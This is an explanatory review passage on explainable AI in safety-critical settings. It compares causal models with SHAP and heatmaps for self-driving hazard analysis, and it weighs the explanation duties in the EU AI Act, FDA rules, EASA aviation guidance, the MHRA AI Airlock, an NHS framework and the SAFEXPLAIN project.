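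$$\Delta=\frac{8-3}{2\times4}=62.5\%$$

Priyadershi and colleagues treat causal methods as necessary wherever the gap between them and ordinary methods is at least 30%. Incident investigation and data management also met this threshold, with gaps of 50%. Ordinary methods did at least as well as causal ones at the other four stages. SHAP was acceptable for defining safety requirements and for verification, and Grad-CAM only for verification. Written reasoning and causal models each scored 4 out of 6 for monitoring a car while it drives.

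The three results stay the same if any single score changes by one step, but they follow almost automatically from the wording of the criteria. If a criterion requires a directed path from cause to effect, a diagram of arrows will meet it but a list won't. The real dispute is over whether the standards require such a path.

### What "causal" means in a safety standard

Priyadershi and colleagues read "causal" in the sense developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes between things that occur together and what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a self-driving car makes braking errors on 4% of trips in heavy traffic and 1% in light traffic, with or without glare. The sun is often low at rush hour, so 80% of trips with glare are in heavy traffic, compared with 20% of trips without it. Errors will then occur on 3.4% of trips with glare and 1.6% of trips without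 it, even though glare doesn't cause them.

Glare looks dangerous, although removing it would prevent no errors. To estimate its real effect, an engineer has to hold the mix of traffic $t$ constant:

$$P(\text{error}\mid do(\text{glare}))=\sum_t P(\text{error}\mid\text{glare},t)\,P(t)$$

If half of all trips are in heavy traffic, the result is 2.5% with or without glare. A model that predicts errors from glare but has no data on traffic would get this wrong, and SHAP values would correctly show that glare raised the model's prediction.

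Priyadershi and colleagues classify SHAP as a method that can only describe associations. This is slightly too strict, because versions of SHAP that put substitute values into a model show how changing an input affects the output. But they do not show what caused the input or what the car did afterwards, and a hazard analysis needs both.

An engineer could also read the standards less strictly, as requiring a well-reasoned account of how an error might arise. People could write such an account themselves, using SHAP and test results as clues. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that other readings would favour causal methods less.

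They also wrongly name SHAP as the most frequent method in the review of driving by Kuznietsov and colleagues, where heatmaps were far more common. This correction does not show that common practice is sound, though, because Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, had the lowest score of all.

### A causal model with missing causes

A diagram of causes can still be wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues fitted one using 1,996 recorded clips of real driving and an NVIDIA driving model, disturbing the images in seven ways at several strengths. The causal model consistently detected that brightness, darkness and random noise changed the car's planned path. It detected the effect of fog only with a looser statistical threshold, and never detected the effects of rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor. A simple comparison of the clean and disturbed clips detected an effect for all seven.

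The results were worse for the kind of question an investigator would ask. Priyadershi and colleagues correctly identified the disturbance from its later effects alone 30.4% of the time, slightly below the 30.8% they would have scored by always naming the most common disturbance.

SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among the top five inputs in 52.9% of the cases where the path changed but the model's written reasoning did not. In one of these cases, extra brightness moved the path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth and the causal model identified a later symptom instead of the cause. However, SHAP was explaining a separate tree-based model that accounted for only 12% of the variation in the path changes. A more accurate model might have produced a better ranking.

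Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that SHAP can still help engineers choose what to investigate, as long as they do not present it as proof of a cause. That seems right. A safety team could use SHAP to find suspicious conditions, then vary those conditions in a simulator and use the measured results as the evidence in the safety case.

The researchers all work at NVIDIA and scored the methods themselves. They plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring and have promised to downgrade any result the raters dispute. They tested only three of the six classes, on one driving model. The mismatch between a ranked list and a chain of causes is clear without further tests, but the exact gaps are tentative until others have repeated the scoring.

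### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Some have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include the triage of emergency patients and safety components in electricity supply. Others come under existing product laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, gives the new start dates for the main duties as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

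Cars, aircraft, trains and ships have their own product laws, and most of the Act's duties do not apply to them directly. EU authorities must take those duties into account when they write each sector's rules.

Three articles concern explanation. The table follows the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026.

| Article | Who benefits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Organisations that use the system | Instructions on its purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight |
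| Article 14 | People who supervise the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it |
| Article 86 | People affected by a decision | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 of the EU AI Act mainly requires information about the system. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a company whose product has no such ability could argue that it has nothing to describe.

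The same article requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act does not specify what kind of interpretation is enough. A regulator might decide that some systems must explain individual outputs to meet this requirement, but a doctor can also interpret a risk score using information about the system as a whole, such as how well calibrated its scores are.

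Article 14 covers supervision in more detail. It requires that supervisors be able to remain aware of automation bias, and mentions interpretation tools only as an example of something that might help. This flexibility is sensible, since heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models. A hospital could perhaps help its supervisors more by training them on cases the system gets wrong.

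In the EU AI Act, only Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and the explanation doesn't have to show how the model computed its output. If a hospital used AI to give an emergency patient low priority, it might meet the requirement without computing SHAP values, by telling the patient that the software recommended low priority and that a nurse agreed because the patient's pulse and blood pressure were normal.

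Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A household that loses power because of grid software therefore has no right to an explanation under Article 86. A patient whose scan was misread by software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device also has no such right.

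The starting date of this right, set out in Article 86, is less clear than the others. Under Article 113, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the sections with the main high-risk duties are postponed. Those sections don't include Article 86, but they do include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so people will probably find the right hard to use before December 2027.

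### American rules on clinical software

American law gives companies an incentive to explain their software's recommendations but does not generally require it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device and so does not need FDA authorisation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely primarily on the software.

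This comes much closer than anything in Article 13 to requiring an explanation of each output. The FDA's guidance on the condition, revised in January 2026, also recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and testing in plain language, and that clinicians be able to see the patient information behind a recommendation. Clinicians also need enough time to review this information, which is a problem for urgent warnings such as sepsis alerts.

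The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the condition does not apply to most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised. This is partly why so many reached the market without explanations.

American law treats explanation partly as a substitute for the regulator's review. If a doctor can check the advice, the FDA does not need to check the software first. This works well for a rule based on published guidelines, because the doctor can look up the guideline and the patient's readings. It is much less convincing for a neural network with a SHAP chart. The chart may show that lactate added 30 points to the risk, but the doctor cannot tell whether 30 points was the right amount.

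### Explainability in aviation

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators from those for people who use a system in operation, such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

For operational use, a company first has to identify which outputs need an explanation. It then has to provide a valid explanation at the right time and make it clear, relevant and detailed enough for the user. A general duty of transparency would not cover the timing. The designers of the Alicante runway assistant planned for timing by setting a reading time for each level of explanation.

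The objective on validity may be the hardest to meet. A company could test whether controllers understand an explanation, but it would also have to show that the explanation matches the program's calculation. It could check this for a search program by rerunning the search with the alternative imposed, but there is no equally simple check for a neural network.

EASA does not assume that every output needs an explanation. A company could argue for a simpler display by citing findings such as those from the TAPAS trials, where most controllers doubted that more information would help. The company would then have to show by other means that the system was safe.

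In November 2025, EASA formally proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems.

### The AI Airlock workshop

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has considered similar questions through its AI Airlock, a programme in which it examines real medical AI products with their developers. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* summarises the views of people from the health service, government, universities and industry who took part in an online workshop on 18 March 2025. It is not formal policy.

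The participants discussed OncoFlow, a system that supports decisions about cancer treatment. One model extracts information from the patient's record, and another matches it to treatments using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. The participants considered three ways to explain the system.

| Approach | What it gives people | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability statement | A written description of how the system works | About the system |
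| Model reasoning | The steps from a patient's data to a recommendation | About one output |
| Quantitative methods | Scores from methods such as SHAP | Usually about one output, but developers can combine them |

Participants agreed that regulators need explanations of the whole model, while clinicians more often need an explanation for a single patient. They also warned that too much detail could reduce clinicians' confidence, and supported screens that start with a summary and let users open further details. They wanted a standard template for written statements, which would make products easier to compare.

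One practical suggestion was that systems should show what information they have not considered. OncoFlow, for example, takes its input from the patient's record, which may not mention that the patient lives alone or would refuse a certain treatment. A list of influential inputs cannot reveal such gaps, because missing information gets no score. If the system showed what was missing, the clinician could ask the patient about it.

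The report is too generous to SHAP in saying it gives regulators confidence that decisions rest on "real data rather than guesses". SHAP can divide any model's output among its inputs, even if the model has learned nothing useful. Participants were more sceptical and pointed out that SHAP and LIME also need explaining.

Workshop participants proposed comparing several methods and checking the results against clinicians' expectations. Neither check is conclusive, because several methods can agree on the same shortcut and plausible explanations can be false. The workshop did not test these ideas on users, so it is evidence of what informed people want from explanations but not of what would make OncoFlow safer.

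For products that cannot be fully explained, the MHRA's report points to existing British and American guidance on risk management for machine learning. The guidance lets manufacturers justify the lack of an explanation and reduce the risk in other ways. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* describes further work with seven candidates between April 2025 and March 2026.

### A proposed framework for the NHS

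England's National Health Service (NHS) requires a safety case and a hazard log for health software, under standards DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy the software. The hazard log records each known danger and what people have done about it. Both standards were written for conventional software and do not specify what evidence a hospital should have about an AI model's reasoning.

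In *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, Gigiu (2025) proposes a framework to fill this gap, drawing partly on the AI Airlock workshop. The framework adds explanations to the existing documents at five points: identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, controlling risks and monitoring it after release. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the NHS has not adopted the framework.

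In one example, averaged SHAP values suggest that a simulated sepsis model relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The developers record this as a hazard because the model might miss unusual cases. After they add data and retrain the model, the SHAP values are better balanced, and the developers put the new values in the safety case.

The first half is a good use of SHAP, because the imbalance gives developers a specific danger to investigate. The second half is weaker, because balanced SHAP values do not show that the new model misses fewer patients. A low average for lactate might be appropriate if few patients have had the test. The developers should instead count how many unusual cases each version misses, but the example gives no such figures.

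Gigiu recognises this limit in general and recommends using explanations only alongside tests of performance and bias. The framework also requires developers to report whether explanations are stable and to record which model version produced them. These records would help investigators after an accident.

Nobody has tried the framework in a hospital. Some of its legal references also need correcting before anyone uses it for compliance. It cites Articles 61 and 62 of the AI Act for monitoring after release, but those numbers come from a draft. In the final Act, Article 72 covers monitoring and Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents.

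### What SAFEXPLAIN delivered

In SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from 2022 to 2025, six partners led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center developed ways to fit AI into the safety procedures for cars, trains and spacecraft. They built working demonstrations and produced software, a catalogue of test scenarios and *AI-FSM* (2024), a set of steps for adding AI to conventional safety management.

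Despite the project's name, much of its work concerns whether to trust a prediction rather than why the model made it. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes three checks. The first detects inputs unlike the training data, such as a dog when the system was trained only on people. The second judges whether the model can predict reliably even when the input is familiar. The third detects images with too little information, for example because objects overlap.

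Such checks are easier to use in a safety case than heatmaps are. Engineers can measure how often a check misses a bad prediction or raises a false alarm, then specify what the system must do when the check raises an alarm.

The SAFEXPLAIN project's architecture also limits how much depends on the AI. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) describes a demonstration in which AI influences a decision but does not make it alone. In the spacecraft version, AI estimates a satellite's position and orientation from camera images while other software checks for sensor faults and gradual changes in the data.

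*SAFEXPLAIN*, by AIKO, the company that led this part of the project, describes a live simulation of one satellite approaching another. The team added sensor noise, delayed images and altered the model. The software detected every problem, and a separate safety module kept assessing whether docking was still possible.

The demonstration is not enough to support AIKO's conclusion that explainable autonomy in space is ready for use, because the team chose the problems it introduced and the account gives no rate of false alarms. Unlike SafeX, SAFEXPLAIN has at least run its checks together. *Making certifiable AI a reality for critical systems* (2025), HiPEAC's announcement for one of the project's webinars, calls the earlier demonstrations for cars, trains and spacecraft "toy examples". A certifier would need to see the checks work on problems the developers had not chosen, and in the conditions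 where the AI is most likely to fail.
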